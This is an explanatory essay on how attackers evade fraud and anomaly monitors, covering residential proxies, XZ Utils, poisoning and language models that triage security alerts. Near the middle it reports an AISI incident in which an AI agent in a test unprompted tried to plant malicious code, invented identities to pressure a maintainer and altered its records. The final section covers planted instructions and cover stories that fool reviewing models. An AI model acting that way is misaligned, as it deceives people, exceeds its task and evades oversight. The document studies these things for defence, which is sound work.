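A fraudster who has copied a customer's device also needs a plausible location. Traffic from a data centre is easy to recognise because public lists show which addresses belong to hosting companies. A residential proxy instead makes traffic appear to come from somebody's home by routing it through their internet connection. Some people knowingly install proxy software in return for payment, and companies use these services lawfully, for example to compare prices in different countries. But the largest proxy networks have relied heavily on devices used without their owners' knowledge.

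In May 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had disrupted 911 S5, a service that sold access to the internet addresses of hijacked home computers. According to the indictment, its operator spread malware through free VPN programs and pirated software from 2014 to July 2022, and took control of millions of computers. These were associated with more than 19 million internet addresses, about 614,000 of them in the US. The operator allegedly earned about $99 million from the sales.

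The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from these addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. It also traced more than 47,000 applications for a disaster loan programme to them. These figures don't show how much of the fraud would have failed from other addresses, because its success also depended on false or stolen identities and on what else the agencies checked.

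Another case in the same announcement shows that fraud can be caught even when the IP address looks normal. Criminals in Ghana and the US used 911 S5 and stolen cards to place about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million on an online shop for American military personnel. Card-fraud systems and federal investigators stopped most of the orders, and the loss was about $254,000, or roughly 5%. The Justice Department did not say which checks caught them.

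Police arrested the alleged operator, and authorities seized 23 domains, more than 70 servers and assets worth about $30 million. The indictment covers a period that ended almost two years before the operation, so the operation came too late to prevent most of the alleged fraud. According to the Justice Department, it did end an attempt to rebuild the service under a new name.

Other residential proxy networks had grown in the meantime. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, which Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) called one of the largest in the world. Google went to court to seize the domains that controlled the devices, and set Android's built-in protection to remove apps containing IPIDEA's code, of which it had found more than 600. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week that month,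 Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. They used the addresses to enter victims' systems and to try common passwords on many accounts. Google believed its action had cut the number of available devices by millions.

Many customers then moved to a competitor, NetNut, which "gained significant popularity after the IPIDEA takedown", Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy networks, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026). On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with NetNut, and Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that the network had at least two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes, and that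 316 distinct clusters of attackers had used it in one week in June. NetNut's owner, the Israeli company Alarum Technologies, said it would cooperate with investigators.

Google again believed it had removed millions of devices from the market, but was more cautious about how long this would last. After the action against IPIDEA, it had seen that an operator who loses devices can buy capacity from competitors and resell it. NetNut also supplied many other brands, so the second action may have reached further than the first. The companies and agencies involved reported how many devices, domains and groups of attackers they had affected, but not whether account fraud fell.

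A bank that instead blocks all traffic from these addresses may lock out its own customers, because the people who live in those homes use the same connections. Google warns that owners of such devices can find their ordinary traffic flagged or blocked.

### Checking whether the details agree

The score at the start of this section multiplies the ratios for different signals as if they were unrelated, so a login can look normal on each signal even when no real device could produce the combination. Defenders can check for such contradictions.

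In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied bots, programs that visit websites while posing as people. Some website owners buy such visits so that advertisers will pay them for an audience that doesn't exist. Researchers who study ordinary traffic usually have to rely on a detector to identify the bots, so they can't count the ones it misses. To avoid this problem, Venugopalan and colleagues built a test site and bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic visitors, giving each service a different secret address. Nobody else knew the addresses, so every recorded visit had to come from a bot.

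Two commercial detectors judged each of the 507,080 requests the site received between September and November 2023. On average, 52.93% got past one detector and 44.56% got past the other, although the detectors' makers advertise accuracy of 99% or more. The advertised figures presumably describe a broader mix of traffic, while this test contained only bots whose sellers had promised realism. Against one detector, the share of requests that got through ranged from under 3% to 97%, depending on the service.

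Few of the bots used home connections. About 83% of the requests came from networks that public lists associate with hosting companies, and around half of those still got through. The bots did falsify their fingerprints, but often badly. The iPhone has been sold with only 12 screen resolutions, but visitors claiming to use one reported 83 different ones. One service sold visits from Europe, and the IP addresses of 99.8% of its requests appeared to be there, but the browser's time zone matched in only 56% of cases.

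Venugopalan and colleagues wrote rules to detect such contradictions. They grouped the properties by subject, such as screen or location, and paired them. For each pair, they counted how many different values of one property appeared with each value of the other. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so a phone model that appears with dozens of screen sizes is suspicious. They started with the values that had the most combinations, identified the impossible combinations and wrote a rule against each.

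They also compared requests over time. The site left a random number in each visitor's browser, so that requests with the same number should come from the same device. If that device's reported count of processor cores later changed, somebody had probably altered it. The site could also flag an internet address whose visitors kept reporting new time zones.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
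| Bot requests missed by the detector alone | 52.93% | 44.56% |
| Missed after adding checks within a request | 29.67% | 23.96% |
| Missed after adding checks over time as well | 29.14% | 23.12% |

Together the rules cut missed requests by 44.95% for the first detector and 48.11% for the second. Nearly all the gain came from comparing properties within a single request. The checks over time added less than one percentage point, and a bot can escape many of them by deleting its cookies.

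The false-alarm rate was 3.16%, or about 70 of the 2,206 requests that students at the researchers' university made to the site. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. At the same rate, a bank with a million logins a day, ten of them attacks, would get more than 31,000 false alarms a day. Bots, however, are far more common than account thieves. Venugopalan and colleagues cite an industry estimate that bots produce about half of all web traffic, so most alarms about bots would be real. A website can also respond to an alarm with a quick puzzle instead of a human review.

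Imitating a whole device is harder than faking one property because the properties have to be consistent with each other. A bot that claims to be a particular phone has to report a screen, processor, memory and touch controls that fit that phone, and a time zone that fits its internet address. The defender can detect the bot from a single contradiction. The software on the test site collected more than 30 properties. If a bot had an independent 95% chance of getting each property right (an invented figure), it would get all of ten properties right about 60% of the time, but all of thirty only about 21% of the time.

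This advantage depends on the attacker making up the values. The bot sellers in the study had no reason to avoid rules that didn't exist yet, but the researchers have since published them. When the researchers wrote the rules using 80% of the traffic and tested them on the rest, detection fell by less than half a percentage point, but all the traffic came from the same 20 services in the same three months. A seller who studied the rules could probably remove the most obvious contradictions. One small service, which sent only 382 requests, may already have been more careful than the others. It got 97% of its requests past each detector, and still got more than 92% through after the researchers added their rules.

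The check can also fail in the other direction, because travellers and users of privacy tools produce honest contradictions.

At login, a defender can also measure how long a message takes to reach the user's device and return, rather than relying only on what the visitor reports. This time depends partly on distance, so it gives a second estimate of location to compare with the internet address. Wiefling and colleagues had Telenor's server take this measurement and found that it could help verify a user's country or region. They also found that an attacker would need access to a device in the right area, not just an ordinary VPN. Residential proxy services sell access to such devices. Relaying traffic through one takes extra time, which a server might be able to notice, but the Telenor results don't show how reliably.

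Stolen profiles are harder to detect than bots. An account thief has to imitate a particular customer's device, but can copy it rather than invent a plausible one, as bot makers usually do. The values in a faithful copy agree with each other because they came from a real computer, so a consistency check won't flag them unless the thief introduces a mistake, such as a location that doesn't match. Fingerprints that the market constructed from other stolen data may contain more errors than direct copies, though nobody has tested this on the profiles it sold. To detect a good copy, the defender needs something that malware could not take from the victim's computer, such as a credential bound to the device's hardware.

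## Can normal timing and a clean history be manufactured?

A thief who has copied a customer's device and location still has to act at a plausible time, from an account with a plausible past. The thief can get the timing right just by waiting. A clean history is harder to produce, because an attacker can't quickly give a new account years of ordinary payments. Monitors treat old accounts as less risky partly for this reason. Most attackers lack the time to build a history, or would spend more on it than they could steal.

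### When a reputation is worth abusing

A history stops protecting anyone once a single betrayal pays more than the reputation cost. Let p be the chance that the betrayal succeeds, G the gain if it does, C the cost of building or buying the history, and L what the attacker expects to lose afterwards, through punishment or lost future income. The betrayal pays when

p × G > C + L

In an invented example, a fraudster spends €2,000 building up a seller's account on an online marketplace, expects to lose another €500 afterwards, and has an 80% chance of getting away with taking payment for goods that don't exist. If the marketplace lets the account collect €1,500 before it delivers anything, the fraudster can expect to take €1,200, which is less than the total cost of €2,500. If the limit is €10,000, the expected takings rise to €8,000. The fraud breaks even at a limit of about €3,100 (€2,500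 ÷ 0.8).

The marketplace can therefore protect itself by limiting what any account can take at once, however good its record. Many businesses instead raise a customer's limits as the record grows, which increases G along with C.

Either cost can be lower than it looks. A dishonest seller earns money while building a reputation, just as an honest one does, so C may be close to zero or even negative. An attacker who steals an account gets its history without having to build it. On the criminal market described in the previous section, the average stolen profile sold for about $25. L is also small for someone who uses a false name, because their real name isn't disgraced.

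### XZ Utils

The best-documented case of an attacker slowly building trust and then abusing it involves XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems include. In February 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On several popular versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines without logging in.

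Jia Tan could publish the release because the project trusted them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates their first contribution to 29 October 2021. That change was small and harmless, and the ones that followed also seem harmless in retrospect. In April 2022, people using other names began to complain on the project's mailing list that changes took too long and that the project needed a new maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the software. The existing maintainer, who was unpaid, replied in June that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. By the end of the year Jia Tan could add changes directly, and in March 2023 they built a release.

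The complaints probably came from invented people. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Nobody on the mailing list seems to have checked this at the time. An unknown address is weak evidence anyway, since many honest people use a separate address for a hobby.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's code changes, mailing list and activity on GitHub, a website where many programmers share code. Only eight of the attacker's commits, or recorded changes to the code, were malicious. Most of the attacker's work went into documentation and translations, which need less skill than the core code and attract less scrutiny. The attacker seems to have produced some of the translations with automatic tools or copied them from other projects. Part of this reputation therefore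 took little effort to build, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make such work even easier.

The attacker also made the malicious code look ordinary. They hid it in binary test files, which compression libraries normally contain and people can't read as source code. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release. These packages usually differ slightly from the public source code, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself. The attacker waited for a busy period in the project, shortly before two major Linux distributions were due to publish new versions.

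The episode lasted almost two and a half years. Even if it had occupied an engineer full-time, at a hypothetical €150,000 a year, it would have cost about €360,000. A government or a large criminal group could easily decide that access to a great many servers was worth that much. A project of this kind can't deter such an attacker by requiring more work before it trusts a maintainer, because volunteers couldn't meet a standard that high either.

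Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by investigating why remote logins were using too much processing power, not from anything in the attacker's record. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora and Debian, two widely used forms of Linux, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. The maintainer then had to review almost three years of the attacker's contributions.

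### Looking for the next one

The contribution record might have helped a monitor pick out Jia Tan, the XZ Utils attacker. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) searched the histories of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for contributors who resembled the attacker. One search looked for people who had approved their own changes, without anyone else's review, soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, 40 had approved their own at least once. Excluding long-standing members and a few special cases left four people, including Jia Tan.

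The other three appeared to be innocent:

| Contributor | Time from first contribution to first self-approved change | Self-approved changes | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 43 | Took over the project after meeting the previous maintainer in person |
| B | 7 months | 7 | Had contributed for years under an older email address |
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 | None |
| C | 20 months | 3 | Used a company email address that matched the maintainer's |

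By these measures, contributor A looks more suspicious than the attacker. Nealon cleared A and C using information from outside the contribution record, such as an in-person meeting or an employer's email domain, which would be hard to supply for an invented person.

Nealon drew the search criteria from accounts of the XZ attack, so the search was bound to find Jia Tan, and its success is little evidence that it would find a different attacker. It also runs into the base-rate problem. It flagged three innocent people out of about 2,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, which would produce about 1,500 false alarms among a million contributors. An investigator could work through that many once. However, an attacker who had read the study could evade the search by asking an accomplice to approve each change.

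The dates in such a record may also be false. Git, the system that stores the project's history, keeps one date for when somebody wrote a change and another for when it entered the project. Jia Tan's first change has a writing date in January 2022 but did not enter the project until July. The writing date looks like part of the project's log, but it normally comes from the contributor's own computer, so an attacker can set it.

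Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone can reliably tell such an attacker from a keen volunteer. They noticed rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but a talented newcomer shows both. A maintainer who suspects every such newcomer will lose helpers, and XZ Utils was vulnerable because it had so few.

Some companies have stopped relying on a contributor's reputation. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting of software-security practitioners, describes one participant whose organisation assumes that any commit could be malicious, whoever wrote it, and others who agreed. Under this policy a clean history doesn't help an attacker, but somebody has to review every change with equal care. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a later meeting with government participants, where people instead stressed that it is important to know who developed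 and supplied the software. That helps only if they can verify the identity. The name Jia Tan was attached to more than 500 changes across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), but nobody could tell from the name who was behind them.

### An AI agent that invented supporters

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried something similar during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and had been given a cybersecurity challenge to solve. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several false identities to press one of them into approving the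 code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

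AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. These results therefore can't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

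All of this happened between 25 and 28 July, so the invented supporters had at most a few days of history. In the XZ case, the people who applied pressure had no visible past either, but they were promoting a contributor whose work the maintainer had already accepted and found useful. The agent had no such record. A more patient agent might build one, and could probably do so for several identities at once, since the work behind a reputation like Jia Tan's would take an AI developer or user far less effort. AISI thought that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert.

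### Payments just under the limit

An attacker can also make a suspicious total look ordinary by spreading it over time. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone who wants to deposit $45,000 without a report might make five deposits of $9,000 on different days. A rule that checks each deposit separately would pass all five.

In 1986 Congress responded by making it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The law raises L, the expected loss, for anyone who tries. It also gives banks a reason to look for repeated deposits just below the limit, a fairly distinctive pattern that an attacker creates by avoiding the report.

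Proving the purpose is difficult. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had split a large payment to a casino into bank cheques of less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove both that he meant to avoid the reports and that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the knowledge requirement for structuring later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove intent to evade the reporting rule.

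Honest people produce the same pattern. A shop that takes its cash to the bank every day may deposit $8,000 or $9,000 at a time for years, perhaps because its insurance covers only a limited amount of cash on site. After complaints that the IRS had seized money from such businesses, Congress in 2019 limited the agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from an illegal source or was split up to conceal another crime. A bank that monitors for structuring has a similar problem because it can't tell from the deposits why they were made.

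The same principle applies wherever a monitor judges events one at a time. For example, people can split a harmful request to an AI service into parts that each look harmless. A detector can respond by adding up small deviations instead of judging each one alone.

### Moving the baseline

Splitting doesn't change the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour. If a detector keeps updating its baseline, a more patient attacker can shift it with events that the detector accepts as normal.

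A simple detector shows how much the shift depends on memory. Suppose it has a baseline of 100 events, takes their average as normal, and flags anything further than a distance θ from it. An attacker submits events at the very edge of the accepted range, and for simplicity nobody else submits any. If the detector averages everything it has ever seen, the first such event moves the average by θ ÷ 101, the second by θ ÷ 102, and so on. After 100 events the average has moved by

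θ × (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/200) ≈ 0.69θ

If the detector remembers only the latest 100 events, each new one replaces an old one and has more influence. The average then moves by

θ × (1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 1.7θ

An event 2θ from the original average would have raised an alarm, but it is only about 0.3θ from the new one. Averaging over a longer history slows the attacker down, but it also makes the detector slower to adjust to legitimate change. In practice, legitimate events would pull the average back, so the attacker would need more time or a larger share of the traffic.

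Rubinstein, Nelson and others measured the effect on a more complicated detector, which monitors traffic volume on a large network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in which many quantities vary together. Traffic on the network's links mostly follows a few such patterns, so the detector learns four of them from one week's data and flags traffic in the next week that doesn't fit. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network in the second week adds irregular extra traffic during the first. PCA picks the patterns that account for the most variation, so the extra traffic makes the learned patterns more like the planned attack.

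Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. They assumed the attacker controlled one site.

| Preparation | Share of attacks the detector missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| About 4% more traffic on the affected links for one week | About 8% |
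| About 10% more traffic for one week | 24% |
| Traffic raised by about 5% from week to week over three weeks | About 50% |

The slow version, called the "boiling frog" strategy, was the most effective, although each weekly step was small. It works because the detector retrains each week on traffic that already includes the previous week's additions. Letting the detector learn more than four patterns did not help.

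*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates three ways of poisoning the detector and presents a defence. It replaces ordinary PCA with a robust version, which uses a measure of variation that a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose daily traffic on a link over a week is 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 units. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2. The median distance from the median, a robust measure, is also 2. If an attacker adds 30 units on the last day, the standard deviation rises to about 12, while the robust measure stays at 2. The robust detector withstood poisoning much better than the original and raised fewer false alarms when poisoned.

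Poisoning can cause false alarms as well as hide an attack. Zohrevand and Glässer describe "swamping", in which unusual data shift the baseline towards themselves and make ordinary events look abnormal. A poisoned detector may then flood its operators with false alarms while it misses the real attack.

Even a robust statistic like the median moves if the attacker in the example raises traffic on four of the seven days. A better formula can't fix this, because a baseline that follows legitimate growth will also follow an attacker who imitates growth slowly enough and supplies enough of the data. Somebody has to find out why the traffic is rising. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* advises operators to track how fast the baseline is moving, stop updating it when the movement looks abnormal, and have an analyst approve large changes.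 These measures take analysts' time, and a sufficiently slow attacker would stay below the speed that triggers a review.

### Fake accounts that also behave normally

People who sell fake followers and reviews have a similar problem. Their accounts have to follow or praise paying customers, and an account that does nothing else is easy to spot. So the sellers also have their accounts follow famous singers or review popular products. This takes almost no effort, and it lowers any score based on the share of an account's activity that is suspicious.

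Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that such dilution can't affect. It treats accounts and the things they follow as two sets of points joined by links, and looks for groups with unusually many links inside them. A group's score is

score = total weight of the links inside the group ÷ number of members

The members include both the fake accounts and their customers. Operators can also give extra weight to members that look suspicious for other reasons, but the main version leaves this out.

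Suppose four fake accounts each follow the same four paying customers, and each link has a weight of 0.5. The group has eight members and 16 links with a total weight of 8, so its score is 8/8 = 1.0. If each fake account also follows ten innocent people, the paid share of the accounts' follows drops from 100% to 29% (16 of 56). But the 40 new links lead out of the group, so they don't change its total weight, and the score stays at 1.0.

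This depends on how the detector weights each link. Popular people have many followers for honest reasons, so a link to them should count for less. Hooi and colleagues give each link a weight of 1 ÷ log(d + 5), where d is the number of followers the target has. With natural logarithms, the weight is about 0.46 for a target with four followers and about 0.07 for one with a million. When the fake accounts also follow ordinary users, the customers' follower counts don't change, so the weights inside the group stay the same.

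Camouflage fails against this detector because it uses a quantity that the fake accounts can't change by adding innocent follows. Camouflage would have worked if the weight depended on how many people the follower follows. For example, if each weight were 2 divided by that number, the weights in the example would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.14 after the forty extra follows, and the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.29.

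### What FRAUDAR guarantees

A large network has too many possible groups to check them all, so FRAUDAR starts with everyone and repeatedly removes the member whose links to the remaining members have the lowest total weight. When nobody is left, it returns the highest-scoring group found along the way. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links.

This shortcut may miss the best group, but the group it returns always scores at least half as much. In the best group, each member's links together weigh at least as much as the group's score, since otherwise removing that member would raise the score. Just before FRAUDAR first removes one of these members, everyone present has links that weigh at least as much as that member's, and so at least as much as the best score. Adding up everyone's links counts each link twice, once at each end, so the score at that point is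 at least half the best possible one.

Hooi and colleagues turned this into a limit on undetected fraud. Suppose m fake accounts serve n customers, and at least a share λ of each customer's followers are fake, because a customer who bought only a few would gain little. If the group that FRAUDAR returns has the score g, the number of paid links that can escape is at most

2 × (m + n) × g × log(m ÷ λ + 5)

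No group can score more than 2g, so the total weight of the paid links is at most 2g × (m + n). Each customer has at most m ÷ λ followers, which sets a minimum weight for each link. Dividing the maximum total weight by this minimum gives the limit on the number of paid links. With 50 fake accounts (m), 100 customers (n), λ = 0.5 and an illustrative g of 0.5, the limit is about 700 of 5,000 possible links. On real TripAdvisor data, 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 businesses would have to post fewer than 2% of the possible reviews to escape detection.

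The guarantee holds even if the fraudster knows the algorithm and the whole network. But it concerns the score of the group that FRAUDAR returns, and an honest group can also score highly. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* that the returned group must contain at least one fraudulent member if the densest fraudulent group scores more than twice as much as the densest honest one. In the toy example, this stricter guarantee would not apply to the fake group if some honest fan club scored 0.6, although FRAUDAR might still find the fake group.

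### Testing it on Twitter

The researchers first planted fake reviews in a sample of Amazon data with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They added 200 fake accounts and 200 products for those accounts to promote, and tried several kinds of camouflage, including hijacked accounts with a real customer's past reviews. Once each fake account had reviewed about eight of the promoted products, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in every case. An older detector reached 0.9 only when the fake reviews were denser and had no camouflage. Camouflage aimed at popular products made some fraud easier to find because it created a new dense group around those products.

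They then ran FRAUDAR on Twitter data from July 2009, which covered 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible follows between them in place. The average follower in the group therefore followed more than 2,900 of the 4,313 accounts.

To check whether these accounts were fraudulent, the researchers sampled 125 from each side. They compared them with 100 random users from outside the group and 100 others chosen for their similar follower counts. The labellers didn't know which set an account came from, and judged it by its profile and tweets, which FRAUDAR had not used.

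| | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the detected group | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Outside users with similar follower numbers | 25% |
| Random outside users | 12% |

41% of the sampled followers and 26% of the accounts they followed had posted advertisements for one of two services that sold followers. Among accounts whose tweets were still available, the figures were 62% and 42%. Such advertisements were very rare in the comparison groups.

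The comparison is good evidence that FRAUDAR found a real market for followers. It is weaker evidence that any particular account was fraudulent, since the labellers found nothing wrong with 43% of the followers and 60% of the accounts they followed. Some of these accounts may have been fraudulent but left no other trace, and others may have been honest. Deletion doesn't prove fraud either, so the comparison groups matter. Since nobody knows how many fake followers Twitter had in 2009, the test can't show what share FRAUDAR missed.

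A seller can still avoid detection by spreading the work. If eight fake accounts each follow two of the four customers in the toy example, every customer still gets four followers. The group now has twelve members and the same total weight, so its score falls from 1.0 to 0.67. But the seller has to maintain twice as many accounts to make the same sales. Hooi and colleagues cite studies that found prices of $20 to $100 for 1,000 followers, or 2 to 10 cents each, which leaves little room for extra costs. Hijacked accounts may cost sellers less, and they come with a genuine history.

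The method also depends on finding a group of accounts, so it would have had little to detect in the case of Jia Tan, who needed only one trusted account and a few others to apply pressure. It also doesn't use timing, which Hooi and colleagues suggested adding because fake follows tend to arrive in short bursts. A seller could avoid the bursts by delivering the followers over several months, but would need customers willing to wait.

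## Can a false explanation persuade a language model that reviews alerts?

Security teams increasingly use language models to triage alerts. This gives intruders a reason to try a cover story, which is a false, innocent-sounding explanation placed where a monitor will read it.

Triage usually starts when a detector raises an alert. Software then collects the events that triggered it, such as logins and commands, and background records about the people and machines involved. The model reads this material and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and a short reason. Some models work as agents and can search the logs for more evidence first. If the verdict is "harmless", the software closes the alert and probably nobody looks at it again. Otherwise the alert goes to a human analyst.

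Most of this material comes from the defender's systems, but some of it is in fields the attacker controls. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions, notes that an accurate log copies the names and request details that a client supplies. The log can therefore contain text that an intruder wrote.

### A simulated company

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed attacks from the first log entry to the analysts' queue in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 internal services, which produce about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale injected 26 types of attack, including an insider who uses emergency access when there is no emergency. The simulation also contains harmless activity that looks suspicious,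 such as engineers using emergency access during a real incident. Because the simulator labels every event, Canale could count the attacks that disappeared at each stage, which a real company can't do.

The detectors look for known attack patterns and for departures from the baseline of each person, device or service. Another program combines their signals into a risk score. If the current risk is r and a new signal has weight w, the new risk is

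1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Rules that fire often get less weight, and the risk halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7. In the triage experiments, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals, which led to 85 alerts for the model to read.

The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status. Its instructions included a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and a requirement to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed an alert if the model classified it as harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7. Canale tested two of Google's models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4.

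### Mistakes without a cover story

The first triage experiment covered two simulated days. The detectors found 39 of the 73 attacks included in the results. One attack can trigger several alerts, so Canale counted it as lost only if no alert about it remained.

| | False alarms a day | Attacks that reached analysts | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 39 of 73 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 of 73 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
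| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 of 73 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but a team that watched only its workload would not notice the lost attacks.

Deception explains few of these losses. In this run, planted instructions appeared in a tenth of the fields that attackers could write, but such text changed hardly any verdicts when Canale tested it separately. In a different set of attacks, which contained no planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of 46 and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28. The models cited only events that were in the alert, and in real attacks more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack. They had often found the right records and judged them harmless.

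Better information helped a little. With the background records, flash-lite passed 30% of all attacks to analysts, compared with 21% without them. Gemini 4 passed on three more attacks when it could search the logs, but false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. Using the detectors alone with a stricter alert threshold might have worked as well as Gemini 4 with search. With a threshold chosen in hindsight, they could have passed on the same number of attacks, 30 of 73, within ten false alarms a day.

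Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found similar errors in a test that also involved no cover stories. They replayed logs from a four-day attack and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and the model missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

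The transcripts suggest one likely reason, which is that the model tends to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert is harmless, although it may have searched in the wrong place. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong.

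Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the case. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed on 18.4% of all alerts, more than any of the earlier versions, but attacks made up 18% of the sample, so few of the alerts it passed on were harmless.

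That result is probably optimistic, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying the failures on the same alerts. The sample also had an easy pattern, since two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule, written with hindsight to pass on every alert from those two, would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The five original versions still missed many of the attack alerts.

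Models can do much better when somebody has already picked out the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms in a set of 100 alerts. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini got 75% of that set right and 51.4% of another set of 35. Most of its errors were false alarms that it took for attacks. Tsegai and colleagues note that this benchmark supplies each alert with a selected recording of network traffic, so the models did not have to decide where to look. They also faced no attacker trying to mislead them.

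### Instructions and cover stories

An attacker can plant instructions for the model to follow, or a cover story meant to make it accept a false explanation.

Canale tested instructions by adding fixed text to attacker-controlled fields and comparing each attack with an otherwise identical copy without the text. When added to every such field, the text caused flash-lite to close one attack and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. The text didn't cause Gemini 4 to close any attacks, and the model became more likely to call the activity malicious.

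Canale used a language model as the attacker to write cover stories. It wrote text for the fields that a real intruder could fill in, saw only the reviewing model's verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. The successful texts presented the activity as ordinary, authorised work and contained no instructions to the reviewing model.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
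| Closed with no planted text | 19 (41%) | 4 (14%) |
| Remaining attacks closed at the first attempt | 6 of 27 (22%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Remaining attacks closed within four attempts | 10 of 27 (37%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Remaining attacks closed within eight attempts | 15 of 27 (56%) | Not tested |

Flash-lite wrongly closed 34 of the 46 attacks (74%), either through its own mistakes or because of a cover story. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 8 of 28 (29%), half of them without any deception. So the stronger model made fewer mistakes of its own and was harder to mislead.

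These numbers are small, and chance may account for some of Gemini 4's four closures, because it doesn't always return the same verdict on the same alert. In the test of fixed instructions, about 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons. However, the attacker was only flash-lite working on a limited budget, and a model that writes better explanations might succeed more often.

Retrying would also be harder in practice because an intruder rarely sees whether a company has closed an alert. The first-attempt figures are therefore probably closer to what an outsider could achieve. Failed attempts are also risky, since more than 80% of all attempts led the model to call the case malicious. Canale suggests that defenders treat repeated probing as a warning sign in itself.

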